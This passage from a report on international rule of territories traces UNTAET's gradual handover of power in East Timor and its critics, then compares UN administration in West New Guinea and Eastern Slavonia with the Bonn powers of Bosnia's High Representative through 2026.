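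The UN had some reasons to be cautious about the CNRT. A vote against autonomy was not a vote for the coalition, which included two parties that had fought each other in a civil war in 1975. But peacekeeping habits probably mattered as much. Suhrke (2001), in *Peacekeepers as nation-builders*, argues that standard peacekeeping procedures shaped UNTAET. In her analysis, UN officials recognised only governments and factions, so they treated the CNRT as a faction towards which they had to be impartial. This was odd, because the CNRT was the leading representative of a movement that had just won nearly four fifths of the vote.

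Planners borrowed heavily from the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK). Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the Transitional Administrator, had run UNMIK for its first few weeks, and he brought a team from there that had no particular knowledge of East Timor.

### An advisory council and a resignation

UNTAET shared power in five main steps.

| Body | In office | Members | What it could do | What the Transitional Administrator kept |
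|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Consultative Council | December 1999 to October 2000 | 15, unelected: 11 Timorese and 4 from UNTAET | Advise on policy and draft regulations | Every final decision |
| Mixed cabinet | July 2000 to September 2001 | 4 Timorese and 4 UNTAET officials; a fifth Timorese joined later | Run departments and propose policy and regulations | The chair, and full power to decide |
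| National Council | October 2000 to July 2001 | 33, later 36, all Timorese and unelected | Review, amend and propose regulations | Selection of the members and the final say on every law |
| Constituent Assembly | From September 2001 | 88, elected | Write and adopt the constitution | Ultimate legislative authority until independence |
| Council of Ministers | September 2001 to May 2002 | All Timorese | Run the government from day to day | The right to set conditions on its powers |

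The National Consultative Council had seven members from the CNRT, three from groups outside it, and one from the Catholic Church. The other four were Vieira de Mello and three of his officials. A senior UNTAET lawyer said the council was kept small so that it could decide quickly in an emergency. Gorjão is unconvinced, because a larger council that only gave advice could hardly have slowed the administrator down.

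By August 2000 the council had approved 31 regulations by consensus, which Vieira de Mello cited as a sign of strong partnership. It is hard to tell from this how much influence the Timorese members had. They may have obtained changes in private, or they may have agreed because he could act without them.

Chopra resigned on 6 March 2000, four months into a two-year appointment. Dodd (2000), in *UN staff battle over independence policy*, a newspaper report from Dili, links the resignation to a World Bank project worth 57 million Australian dollars, which was to let elected village and sub-district officials choose what to rebuild first. Several senior UNTAET officials opposed the elections, above all Jesudas Bell, the head of territorial administration. The project went ahead, but Chopra's defence of it had set him against Bell.

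In his resignation letter, Chopra accused some of his colleagues of "Stalinist" and "colonialist" practices. As an alternative policy, he proposed that UNTAET name a date for independence, hold early elections, hand over power, and then stay for years to help the new government build its capacity. He predicted that otherwise the mission would drift, hold an election in 2001 as a way out, and leave the Timorese with "no genuine capacity built".

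Chopra went further in an interview two months later, reported in Riley (2000), *Selfish bureaucrats ruining East Timor, says ex-UN planner*. He said officials cared more about their next posting than about the country, to a degree that "borders on criminal negligence". He compared Vieira de Mello to a "pre-constitutional king" with enormous powers who could barely control his own organisation. Chopra also said that colleagues had frozen him out, removing first his computer and then his desk.

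These are one man's accusations against people he had quarrelled with. Vieira de Mello replied that it was a shame Chopra had not raised the problems earlier, and Chopra answered that the officials he accused had intercepted his memos. But Chopra's comparison with a king identifies a real weakness in sole rule. Vieira de Mello could repeal any law in East Timor, yet he depended on a small group of subordinates for information. No parliament, opposition or audit court could give him a different account. Chopra's main complaint in *The UN and East Timor* (2001) is about the same centralisation. He writes that UNTAET had planned to give district administrators real political authority, and that officials thwarted the plan.

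### Half a cabinet

Pressure on the UN grew in the spring of 2000. In April Vieira de Mello set up councils in the thirteen districts, but these too were only advisory. In May José Ramos-Horta, the CNRT's vice-president and a Nobel peace laureate, met Kofi Annan and demanded that Timorese replace all the UN's district administrators and that the UN set a date for its departure.

Vieira de Mello then proposed a coalition government at a conference in Tibar, west of Dili. In *SRSG's speech/ Radio UNTAET interview on new Cabinet* (2000), he recalls that the Timorese responded enthusiastically and that the Security Council endorsed the proposal. The National Consultative Council approved the change on 14 July, and UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/23* (2000) created the cabinet the same day.

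Timorese took charge of internal administration, infrastructure, economic affairs and social affairs. This was a significant change, because Timorese ministers now gave instructions to international staff. But UN officials kept police, justice, finance and political affairs, and so still controlled force and money. Vieira de Mello chaired the cabinet. Green Left's *EAST TIMOR* (2000) pointed out that the cabinet was responsible to him and that he retained full decision-making powers.

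He explained his reasons in August 2000 to the CNRT's first congress in East Timor. According to the transcript published by UNTAET (2000), he said it had become clear by April that consultation "was not sufficient". UNTAET had asked for views on major policies but kept responsibility for designing and carrying them out. People had also criticised the consultative council as unrepresentative and secretive. He said the mission had not involved the Timorese as much as they were entitled to, and he took responsibility and expressed regret where this was due to UNTAET's omissions or neglect.

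The admission is notable because nobody in the hall had the power to remove Vieira de Mello from office. He made it within nine months of his arrival, while the UN took far longer to express regret over the Mitrovica camps. The admission had no legal consequences, but the CNRT could impose some in practice. Vieira de Mello told the congress that without partnership the UN could not have acted in East Timor at all.

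The National Council replaced the consultative council in October. It included a member from each district, along with representatives of political parties, women's groups, students, farmers, trade unions, employers and religious communities. Gusmão became its speaker. It could propose legislation, which the earlier council could not, and could also amend drafts, according to the East Timor Law Journal (2012). But Vieira de Mello chose the members after consulting each group, and regulations still needed his signature. La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese organisation that monitors foreign institutions in the country, later wrote that the two councils were "only places for debate". It described the result as a virtual occupation that bred mistrust and made it harder to build a professional civil service.

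In December 2000 the Timorese cabinet members threatened to resign unless they got more authority. They complained that they had no real power or resources, and compared themselves to caricatures of ministers in a banana republic. UNTAET had told the public that the whole cabinet shared responsibility for policy, so they were taking blame for decisions that the UN Transitional Administrator could make without them.

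Gorjão adds that the dispute involved private interests. Infrastructure minister João Carrascalão belonged to a family that had acquired a lot of land under Portuguese rule, and UNTAET's land unit was considering only title deeds from the Indonesian period. Some Timorese journalists said he had orchestrated the threat to get control of the unit. A few days later the cabinet moved the unit to his ministry, and eventually left the settlement of land claims until after independence. Sharing power made the government more responsive to Timorese leaders, but not always to the public.

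Gusmão also grew more critical, saying that UNTAET was replacing foreigners with Timorese too slowly. In a New Year message, he attacked the "obsessive acculturation" of his people to standards that hundreds of international experts had brought. He resigned from the National Council in March 2001. In *East Timor*, Chesterman (2001) attributes the resignation to a dispute over how to draw up the constitution and reports that it increased doubts about a smooth transition.

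### Elections and independence

By then Timorese leaders were largely setting the timetable. In February 2001 the National Council approved a plan to elect an 88-member Constituent Assembly on 30 August, the second anniversary of the independence vote. Vieira de Mello turned the plan into a regulation in March. Gorjão argues that UNTAET had in a sense lost control, and that from then on it concentrated on leaving.

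Turnout was 91.3 per cent, and 16 parties took part. Fretilin, the party that had led the independence movement in the 1970s, won 57.3 per cent of the vote and 55 seats. On 20 September 2001 UNTAET appointed an all-Timorese Council of Ministers under Mari Alkatiri of Fretilin. Gusmão and Vieira de Mello had both wanted a broader government. As administrator, Vieira de Mello could legally have refused to appoint the council, but he could hardly have justified refusing after organising the election himself.

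The Transitional Administrator still kept legal authority. The regulation that created the Council of Ministers, which UN Peacekeeping has published, made the council's powers subject to any further conditions he might specify. In practice he stepped back. He had chaired the previous cabinet, but UN News' *East Timor* reports that he attended the council's first formal meeting only "on an exceptional basis".

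The Assembly adopted a constitution on 22 March 2002 by 72 votes to 14. Gorjão considers that majority misleading. The constitution needed only 60 votes, and Fretilin and one small ally had 61, so they did not have to compromise with anyone else. They gave most executive power to the prime minister, a post Fretilin held, and little to the president, because Gusmão was likely to win that office. The Assembly then turned itself into the first parliament without a new election. Gorjão would have preferred a broad, unelected commission to write the text and a referendum to approve it.

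In 2000, Vieira de Mello had proposed to the CNRT congress that voters accept or reject a provisional constitution on the day they elected the Assembly. Timorese politicians chose a faster route. To insist on a more inclusive process, UNTAET would have had to overrule them, after they had spent two years asking it not to.

Gusmão won the presidential election of April 2002 with 82.6 per cent of the vote. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002, taking the official name Timor-Leste, and UNTAET ceased to exist.

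### "Benevolent despotism"

The best-known critique is *Benevolent Despotism* (2001), by the American lawyer Joel Beauvais. Vieira de Mello, the UN administrator, had used the phrase himself. In his 2000 paper *How Not to Run a Country*, he also doubted whether anyone knew how the UN could govern fairly with absolute power in a society recovering from war.

Beauvais saw a conflict between UNTAET's short-term task of governing East Timor and its long-term task of preparing the Timorese to govern themselves. Gorjão quotes him as saying that the mission wanted to keep central control, reduce the risk of early failures and produce visible early results. Each of those aims gave its officials a reason to do the work themselves. A foreign specialist can usually draft a budget faster than a trainee, but if the specialist drafts every budget, the trainee will not have learned how by the time the specialist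 leaves.

He did not conclude that sole rule is always wrong. He thought an advisory council suited only a very short emergency phase, after which the administration should move to government by a mixed cabinet. He conceded that this model does not fully solve the problem of unelected representatives, but thought it the best balance available. Kondoch (2001) wanted the administrator to have less power from the beginning, with local consultation and stronger checks and balances.

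Gorjão doubts that any of this would have been enough. A national interim government can gain the legitimacy it lacks by later winning an election, but a UN administration never can. More efficient planning would not change that, so he recommends that such missions be rare, brief and narrow, with a fixed timetable from the first day. His objection holds for elections, but courts and auditors can still check a UN administration.

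Money was the most visible grievance. Vieira de Mello himself said in 2000 that something was clearly wrong when UNTAET could cost 692 million dollars while East Timor's whole budget was a little over 59 million. The mission's cost was nearly twelve times the budget of the government it was building. The American journalist James Traub, in an article republished by Global Policy Forum, put the territory's own projected revenue at 16 million dollars. No elected body approved the first full budget, which Vieira de Mello enacted as UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/21* (2000).

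The comparison is a little unfair, because UNTAET's costs included several thousand soldiers whom East Timor needed, and the mission could not spend its own budget on local administration. Residents still saw the contrast every day. Gorjão reports unemployment of 80 per cent and UNTAET wages of five dollars a day for local staff, while Chesterman describes a four-star floating hotel for foreigners, moored off the old governor's house. The Carnegie Council's *The Successes and Failures of UN Intervention in East Timor* (2001) includes a complaint that resources went into hotels and supermarkets for foreigners before roads and local markets.

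Language barriers made matters worse. Chesterman notes that the UN could not require its staff to speak Portuguese, Tetum or Indonesian, the languages of Timorese politics, daily life and schooling. The main working language was English, which only about one adult in fifty spoke. The UN recruited centrally and did not ask for local expertise. It often paired a foreign official with a Timorese colleague and called this training, but officials who could run a customs post could not necessarily teach someone else to do it, and Chesterman observes that the Timorese colleague often just watched.

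Vieira de Mello agreed with much of this. In *UN Operation in East Timor*, a talk on the lessons of the mission, he calls governance perhaps the UN's greatest weakness. The UN had sent generalists where it needed bankers, customs officers and engineers. He also advises administrators to delegate executive, legislative and judicial responsibility to local people as soon as possible, to avoid looking like a new colonial power. But he says they should keep "ultimate authority" while doing so, which is what the Timorese ministers had objected to.

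### The case for UNTAET

UNTAET's defenders point first to the condition of the territory. Portugal had educated very few Timorese. Garrison (2005), in *Who should harvest the fruits of victory?*, counts 39 at university in 1974. Indonesia expanded schooling but gave most senior and technical posts to Indonesians, who left in 1999. To find people for the courts, INTERFET air-dropped leaflets asking anyone with legal training to come forward. About sixty did so within two months, and none had ever been a judge or prosecutor. Ministries handed over at the end of 1999 would have gone to people with no offices, few records and little experience.

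The administration's practical record is also respectable. It helped most of the refugees to return, reopened schools and clinics, and had more than 5,000 Timorese on the civil payroll by August 2000. Apart from occasional raids, its troops kept the militias on the other side of the border. In June 2000 Vieira de Mello told the Security Council to expect elections in the second half of 2001, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Sergio Vieira de Mello* (2000). The elections were peaceful and took place on time.

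These facts support a large international presence and perhaps some months of direct rule, but they are weaker grounds for excluding Timorese from decisions. Someone who has never managed a budget can still decide whether a road or a clinic should come first, and CNRT volunteers had been running schools and distributing aid before most UN officials arrived. Even Vieira de Mello said the first arrangement stopped working in April 2000, only five months after he took over.

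Justice remained the weakest area. In November 2000 Vieira de Mello told the Council that the justice sector seriously lacked resources (United Nations, 2000). UNTAET set up special panels of Timorese and foreign judges to try the crimes of 1999, but most of the senior suspects were in Indonesia, which would not hand them over. One critic in *East Timor Case Study* (PKSOI, 2020), a US Army institute's collection of material, accused the UN of using the cost and trouble of an international tribunal as an excuse, and thought an organisation with almost sovereign power in the country could have done more. However, UNTAET's power ended at the border, and only the Security Council could have created such a tribunal.

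### Where people could complain

UNTAET had far fewer institutions for handling individual complaints than UNMIK, and almost none in its first year. It announced an ombudsperson in 2000, but the office did little before mid-2001, and no regulation ever defined its powers. In January 2001 the cabinet agreed on interim terms of reference for an Inspector General, which the Transitional Administrator was to give him (UNTAET 2001), so the inspector took his instructions from the head of the administration he inspected.

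Neither office seems to have published a body of findings like that of the Human Rights Advisory Panel in Kosovo, and there is little evidence that either changed an important decision. The UN also had immunity, so a resident with a grievance against UNTAET had to rely on the UN's internal claims process. One critic quoted by the Carnegie Council called the bureaucracy opaque and wrote that the UN thought it was giving people a voice but never told them how to use it.

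Political pressure was the effective check on UNTAET. Ramos-Horta could take a demand to the Secretary-General, and Timorese ministers could embarrass UNTAET by threatening to walk out. The mission took Gusmão's public criticism seriously because it relied on his popularity to keep the peace. This made UNTAET more accountable to Timorese leaders than UNMIK ever was to Kosovo's. Political pressure did much less for a labourer whom a UN department had underpaid, or a villager whose land the department was using, unless a Timorese leader took up the case.

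### The breakdown of 2006

For a few years the UN presented East Timor as a success. It reduced its presence in stages, and by early 2006 only a small political office remained. That January, soldiers from the western districts petitioned the president, complaining that officers from the east discriminated against them. They left their barracks in February, and in March the army's commander dismissed 594 of them, about 40 per cent of the army.

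A protest in Dili by the dismissed men turned violent on 28 April. In late May the army and the police, which had both armed civilians, fought each other in the capital. On 25 May soldiers shot dead at least eight unarmed police officers whom UN staff were escorting to safety after a ceasefire. Gangs then burned houses, often choosing them by whether the owner came from the east or the west.

That October, a UN commission of inquiry reported up to 38 deaths in April and May and about 150,000 displaced people. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) puts the displaced at more than a tenth of the population. The government had to ask Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal for troops and police. Alkatiri resigned in June. In August the Security Council created a new UN mission, which took over policing but not the government and stayed until the end of 2012.

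The commission mainly blamed frail state institutions and weak rule of law. It named Timorese officials, including the interior and defence ministers and the army's commander, as responsible for passing weapons to civilians. An elected government had made most of the decisions the commission examined, four years after UNTAET left.

UNTAET's part was less direct, and clearest in the security forces. Its planners had assumed the new state would have no army, so they kept Falintil, the resistance's guerrilla force, in a camp in the hills. By early 2000 discipline there was failing. UNTAET commissioned a study of the options that June and decided in September to create a defence force. Gorjão estimates that the delay wasted a year. UNTAET then let Falintil's own commanders choose the first 650 soldiers from about 1,900 veterans. Easterners dominated the new force, and many of the veterans left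 out were bitter.

Meanwhile, UNTAET built the police force partly around several hundred officers who had served under Indonesia. The new state therefore had an army and police with opposite histories and no settled division of tasks. Better planning might have avoided this, although letting Falintil choose its own men was the kind of local control that UNTAET's critics had demanded.

Shoesmith argues in *Timor-Leste* that the constitution's division of power between president and prime minister built the old rivalry between Gusmão and Alkatiri into the state. According to *Reconciliation and conflict resolution in East Timor* (2012), the UN had no overall plan for peacebuilding and added reconciliation to its mandate only after the crisis. The government and its partners had also not carried out the large-scale reconciliation efforts that a Timorese truth commission recommended in 2005.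 This was despite roughly 4 billion dollars from the UN, the World Bank and some 50 donors, a figure given in a lecture at the University of Oxford (2012).

Cunliffe (2006) gives the most hostile reading in *East Timor*, an opinion article written during the crisis, treating the crisis as proof that outsiders cannot win self-determination for anyone. That goes too far, because the Timorese had won the vote themselves and their own leaders made the worst choices of 2006. Ingram argues more persuasively in *Building the wrong peace* that UNTAET largely fulfilled its mandate on security and governance, but that this was not enough to create lasting stability.

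Annan drew a different lesson in June 2006, when he told the Security Council that nobody can build democratic institutions in a few short years. Chopra's resignation letter suggests how Annan and the critics who thought the UN had ruled for too long can both be right. Chopra had wanted the UN to give up power early and then stay for a long time to help. A mission can train a country's police, for example, without governing the country. UNTAET instead kept ultimate power until the last day, and its successors then reduced their help quickly.

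### Timor-Leste since the UN left

Howard (2013), in *State-building through neotrusteeship*, compares the two territories and finds more promise in East Timor's UN-led model than in Kosovo's. Events since then have mostly supported that judgement. East Timor's government has changed after elections several times without a return to the violence of 2006. Freedom House raised the country from "partly free" to "free" in its 2018 report and still rated it free in 2025, with a little over 70 points out of 100. Press freedom is good for the region but has declined. Reporters Without Borders ranked the country 10th in the world in 2023 and 39th in 2025.

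On 26 October 2025 Timor-Leste became the eleventh member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which it had applied to join in 2011. Indonesia, which had ruled it for 24 years, supported the application. Gusmão was prime minister at the time and Ramos-Horta was president. The country remains poor and relies largely on shrinking savings from oil and gas, so it joined partly to find other sources of income.

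A month earlier, students in Dili had protested against a plan to buy new cars for all 65 members of parliament. Police used tear gas, and protesters burned a vehicle. Parliament cancelled the purchase within days and soon voted to abolish lifetime pensions for its members.

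## West New Guinea, Eastern Slavonia and Bosnia: other forms of international rule

Thirty-seven years before it took over East Timor, the UN governed West New Guinea, another territory that Indonesia claimed, and then handed it to Indonesia. The Netherlands had kept this western half of the island of New Guinea in 1949, when the rest of the Dutch East Indies became independent as Indonesia. In 1961 the Dutch opened a partly elected council with a Papuan majority, as a step towards self-government. Indonesia responded by landing soldiers on the coast. The United States feared that Indonesia would turn to the Soviet Union, so it pressed the Dutch to give way.

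### West New Guinea: a bargain between two states

The Netherlands and Indonesia signed the New York Agreement on 15 August 1962. No Papuan was a party to it. The Dutch were to hand West New Guinea to a UN Temporary Executive Authority (UNTEA), which could pass it on to Indonesia at any time from 1 May 1963. The Papuans would decide by the end of 1969 whether to stay with Indonesia, so Indonesia would already be governing them when they chose. The UN's authority came from the two governments' consent and a General Assembly resolution, without Chapter VII. The two governments split the cost.

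UNTEA governed for seven months from 1 October 1962, mostly under the Iranian diplomat Djalal Abdoh, with about 1,500 Pakistani troops. It replaced departing Dutch officials, kept the hospitals and courts open, and transferred the territory to Indonesia on the first permitted day. The agreement also required it to protect the inhabitants' rights and consult their councils before making new laws. But on 31 December 1962 the Indonesian flag replaced the Dutch one beside the UN's, four months before the handover and more than six years before the vote.

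Indonesia called that vote the Act of Free Choice. Under the agreement, all adult men and women were eligible to take part, "in accordance with international practice". Indonesia argued that the population was too scattered and too inexperienced in voting to hold a ballot. Instead, it used *musyawarah*, an Indonesian custom of discussing a question until everyone agrees. Eight regional assemblies with a total of 1,026 members decided for about 800,000 people.

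Districts elected some members, officially recognised political, social and religious organisations named others, and local councils picked the rest from among traditional chiefs. Indonesian officials, who had restricted political meetings in the territory since 1963, supervised the whole process. A Papuan who wanted independence therefore had no legal party to join and little chance of selection.

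The UN's part was to "advise, assist and participate". UN experts were supposed to stay after 1963 to help prepare the vote, but they never took up the work. The Secretary-General's representative, the Bolivian diplomat Fernando Ortiz Sanz, arrived with a small staff in August 1968. He suggested ordinary voting in the towns and collective consultation in the interior, but Indonesia refused. His team observed the selection of only 195 of the assembly members. When the assemblies met in July and August 1969, members answered publicly, in front of Indonesian officials, and none chose independence.

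Ortiz Sanz reported reservations about freedom of speech, but concluded that an act of free choice had taken place "in accordance with Indonesian practice". The agreement had required international practice, so he conceded most of the critics' case by changing the wording. In November 1969 the General Assembly took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions, after several African states had failed to win the Papuans a further vote. Chakravarthi Narasimhan, a senior UN official at the time, told the Associated Press in 2001 that the process had been "a whitewash".

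The UN's defenders can say that the agreement probably prevented a war, and that by 1969 the UN had no means of making Indonesia hold a proper ballot. The argument that the terrain made such a ballot impractical is weaker, because in 1964 Australia, which ran the eastern half of the same island, held an election there in which every adult could vote.

UNTEA did what the two governments had asked, on time, and it would be hard to accuse it of exceeding its powers. An audit office or a complaints panel might have caught individual abuses, but the main harm to the Papuans came from the mandate. To prevent that, they would have needed a say in drafting it. An armed independence movement is still fighting Indonesia.

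### Eastern Slavonia: a short mandate with an agreed end

Eastern Slavonia is a strip of Croatia on the Danube, around the town of Vukovar. The Yugoslav army and Serb paramilitaries seized it in 1991 and drove out most of the Croats. By the autumn of 1995 Croatia had recaptured nearly all the other Serb-held land, and most of the Serbs there had fled. In November local Serb leaders signed an agreement with the Croatian government in the village of Erdut. The UN would run the area for a year, or two at most, before it returned to Croatia. The Serbs signed under threat of a Croatian attack and pressure from Belgrade to settle, but unlike the Papuans they took part in the negotiations.

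The Security Council created the UN Transitional Administration for Eastern Slavonia (UNTAES) in January 1996. Its first head, Jacques Paul Klein, was an American diplomat and air force general. Unlike any Special Representative in Kosovo, he controlled the troops as well as the civilian staff. He had about 5,000 soldiers with tanks for an area small enough to drive across in an hour or two.

Klein thought the mandate explained much of the mission's success. In a 2002 speech that Chesterman quotes, he said it had "just thirteen sentences that could be distilled into six quantifiable objectives". He compared this with Bosnia, where he had also worked. The wartime UN force there had operated under at least 70 Security Council resolutions. The peace agreement that followed ran to 150 pages and 11 annexes, and later declarations added 40 pages. He argued that if the Council's members cannot agree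 on a political outcome, the mandate will be vague and the mission will suffer for as long as it lasts.

Klein was praising his own mission, and the mandate's brevity probably mattered less than the parties' earlier agreement on who would own the territory. That agreement allowed the Council to write thirteen clear sentences. Kosovo had no such agreement, and adding a few sentences to Resolution 1244 would not have produced one. Klein also called the mandate "the floor (but not the ceiling)" for what a mission does. This is a sensible attitude in a manager, but the people he governs may want the mandate to limit his powers as well.

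The agreed return of Eastern Slavonia to Croatia also left the UN administrator with less governing to do. Stahn notes that UNTAES mostly used executive power and made few general laws. In May 1997 it issued a single directive that abolished the local Serb authorities' legislation and restored Croatian law. Unlike UNMIK, it could reinstate the laws of the state that was about to take over.

The mission demilitarised the area within a month in 1996, built a mixed police force and organised local elections in April 1997. That June its staff and investigators from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia arrested Slavko Dokmanović, a former mayor of Vukovar, after luring him across the Danube with the prospect of a meeting with Klein. Dokmanović challenged the arrest before the tribunal, which upheld it. In Kosovo, Zeqiri and the bus bombing suspects had no such hearing before judges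 on whether international officials had detained them lawfully.

UNTAES handed Eastern Slavonia to Croatia on 15 January 1998, without a war. It is less clear how well the mission served the region's Serbs, tens of thousands of whom left during it and in the following years. Many had fled there from other parts of Croatia and were living in houses whose Croat owners wanted them back, so they would have had to move anyway, but they often could not return to their old homes. Others left because they had no work or did not trust the Croatian authorities.

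The Serb share of Vukovar's population fell from 34.9 per cent in the 2011 census to 29.7 per cent in 2021. The number of Serbs fell too, and Croats have also been leaving the town. Croatian law gives a minority's language and script equal official status in a municipality if the minority is at least a third of the population, a threshold Vukovar's Serbs no longer meet. Even when the Serbs still met it, Croatian veterans smashed the new Cyrillic signs in 2013, and the town council later restricted their use.

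This is still a fair result compared with the rest of Croatia. Perhaps 200,000 Serbs fled within days during the offensives of 1995, and few came back. In eastern Slavonia, a Serb community survived, with its own schools and elected councillors. The UN could use measurable objectives to show that it had finished its job, but most of them covered conditions on the day of the handover. After that, UN police monitors stayed for nine months and an OSCE mission for some years. The Serbs' long-term security depended on Croatian promises that the UN could no longer enforce.

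### Bosnia: a High Representative above elected governments

The peace agreement that Klein found so sprawling, negotiated at Dayton, Ohio, ended the Bosnian war of 1992–95. It kept Bosnia and Herzegovina as one state but divided it into two "entities", the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and a Federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats. The central government was weak, and representatives of each of the three peoples could block its decisions.

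Annex 10 of the Dayton agreement created a High Representative to oversee its civilian side. The Peace Implementation Council, made up of states and organisations that support the agreement, chooses him through its Steering Board. He reports to the Security Council, but he is not a UN official, and the Security Council did not create his office as a subsidiary organ. Bosnia has had elected governments throughout, so he has never had to run the schools or collect the garbage, but he intervenes in the governments' work when he decides that he should.

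At first, Bosnia's High Representative had few means of enforcing the civilian part of the Dayton agreement. Most of Annex 10 concerns monitoring, coordinating and encouraging, but it also makes him the "final authority in theatre" on interpreting that part of the agreement. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council met in Bonn and welcomed his intention to use that authority to make binding decisions. He could impose interim measures when the parties failed to agree, and act against officials who broke or obstructed the agreement. Stahn describes these "Bonn powers" as largely the product of necessity and the High Representative's interpretation of his own mandate. Nobody amended the treaty, and Bosnia's voters and parliaments did not approve the change.

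By the end of 2005, successive High Representatives in Bosnia had issued more than 700 decisions, on matters ranging from national symbols to the removal of presidents. Well over a hundred of them imposed or amended laws, and nearly 200 officials lost their posts.

| Year | High Representative | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Carlos Westendorp | Imposed a national flag after parliament could not agree on one |
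| 1999 | Carlos Westendorp | Removed Nikola Poplašen, the elected president of Republika Srpska |
| 1999 | Wolfgang Petritsch | Rewrote property laws so that refugees could reclaim their homes |
| 2001 | Wolfgang Petritsch | Removed Ante Jelavić, the Croat member of the state presidency |
| 2004 | Paddy Ashdown | Removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day, over the failure to arrest war crimes suspects |
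| 2022 | Christian Schmidt | Changed the Federation's constitution and the election law on election night, after the polls had closed |
| 2023 | Christian Schmidt | Made it a crime to disobey the High Representative's decisions |

### No appeal

The High Representative usually dismissed officials without a hearing or a right of appeal. Many orders also barred them indefinitely from any public post or party office.

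In 2000, Bosnia's Constitutional Court found a way to review some of the High Representative's decisions, in a case about a border police law that Petritsch had imposed. It reasoned that he had acted in place of parliament, so the law was an ordinary Bosnian law whose content the court could review. This did not help officials he had dismissed. In July 2006, in a case brought by two of them, the court ruled that the lack of any remedy violated the European Convention on Human Rights. High Representative Christian Schwarz-Schilling responded in March 2007 with an order that treated any attempt to set up a domestic review of his office's decisions as an attempt to undermine the peace agreement. Later that year, the dismissed officials also failed at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

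The Venice Commission had examined the High Representative's powers in March 2005. It accepted that Bosnia had needed them just after the war and had benefited from them, but thought that an unelected foreigner's power to make laws was incompatible in principle with democracy and harder to justify each year. The commission was most critical of the dismissals, because taking away a person's job and political career should require a fair hearing, proof of serious misconduct and a right of appeal. It recommended phasing the powers out and, in the meantime, having a panel of independent lawyers review decisions that affected individuals. The office did not set up a panel, though even the weak remedy that UNMIK gave Kosovo in 2006 would have been an improvement.

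### The "European Raj"

The best-known attack on the office of High Representative is *Travails of the European Raj*, a 2003 Journal of Democracy article by Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin of the European Stability Initiative, a think tank. They compared Ashdown's Bosnia with British India in the early nineteenth century, whose liberal administrators believed that they could modernise a country by decree and that its people were not yet ready to govern themselves. They argued that foreigners in Bosnia set the agenda, imposed it and punished those who resisted. In their account, the Bonn powers began as an emergency tool against wartime nationalists who were wrecking the peace, but by 2003, with that emergency over, High Representatives were using them more often, and for ordinary reforms that any parliament might debate.

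Their deeper complaint was about the effect on Bosnian politics. If the High Representative will impose an unpopular but necessary law, local politicians don't have to risk votes by supporting it, and they can denounce it while enjoying its benefits. Their failure to compromise then seems to show that the country still needs a High Representative.

Ashdown rejected the comparison with the Raj, and defenders of the office can cite some strong examples. Petritsch's property laws helped refugees recover about 200,000 homes, often from people with connections to the ruling parties. Parliaments under those parties were unlikely to pass such laws. Under Ashdown, the Bosnian parliaments approved a single army and a common value added tax, though they knew he could use his powers if they refused. Defenders also point out that the Dayton constitution gives politicians so many ways to block a decision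 that a deadlock need not reflect what voters want. The UK government's *The political crisis in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a statement to the Security Council in October 2025, calls the office vital and legitimate and stresses that the Council has endorsed the Bonn powers in several Chapter VII resolutions.

The nearest thing to a test came after Ashdown left in 2006, when his successors used the powers much less and Bosnian politicians did not start to compromise. A package of constitutional reforms failed by two votes that April, and little of importance followed for years. Supporters of the office take this as proof that it was needed. Knaus and Martin could reply that politicians who had relied on a foreign arbiter for a decade would not change their habits quickly, especially while he could still go back to using his powers as before. The stalemate is consistent with both views, but the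 property laws are good evidence that the powers could do things that elections at the time could not. The laws do not support dismissing people without a hearing, a separate power that an appeal body could have checked without affecting them.

### The office in 2026

Schmidt, a former German minister, revived the powers after he took office in 2021. His main opponent was Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, who refused to recognise him and signed laws that Schmidt had annulled. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that a Bosnian court sentenced Dodik in February 2025 to a year in prison and barred him from political office for six years for defying the High Representative. An appeal court upheld the verdict that August, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Unlike officials dismissed by decree, Dodik had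 a trial and an appeal, but Schmidt himself had written the offence into the criminal code to protect his own orders.

Russia and China do not recognise Schmidt's appointment, because the Security Council never endorsed it. When the Secretary-General forwarded Schmidt's report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 October 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), he added that not all Council members acknowledged Schmidt. The Council's lawyers have not settled whether the appointment legally requires the Council's endorsement, a unanimous Steering Board or the consent of the Bosnian parties. Security Council Report suggests asking the UN's legal counsel.

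Pressure from Washington, not a Bosnian vote or a court, helped to remove Schmidt as High Representative. In October 2025 the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik and told the Council that it was "no longer pursuing nation-building or heavy-handed international intervention". Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026 and cited "huge and unexpected" American pressure as one of the reasons, according to BSS's *US, Europeans fail to agree on new diplomat overseeing Bosnia peace deal* (2026), an AFP report. A High Representative therefore answers mainly to the most powerful governments behind his office.

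Those governments could not agree on a successor. According to the same report, the United States backed the Italian Antonio Zanardi Landi, while Britain and Germany supported the Frenchman René Troccaz. On 30 June the Steering Board's ambassadors made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from the next day, and aimed to fill the post by 14 July (OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026)). They missed that date, and Crishock kept the full mandate "without objection" (OHR's *Statement of the Chair of the PIC SBA* (2026)). He was still acting High Representative at the end of October (Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026)). Russia argues that the Dayton agreement provides for no such post.

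Views on the powers have hardly changed. Schmidt told a German newspaper that his successor must keep them until local politicians show that they will pass state laws, and that Bosnia sometimes needs more stick than carrot (Dnevni avaz, *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH*, 2026). Petritsch, who removed Jelavić in 2001, is now among those who question the office altogether (Ferstl, *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*, 2026). Within Bosnia, Serb and Croat leaders want to abolish or weaken the post, while Bosniak officials want to preserve its powers. Most members of the Security Council backed the office and its executive powers in the debate of 30 October (Glas Slavonije, *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR*, 2026).

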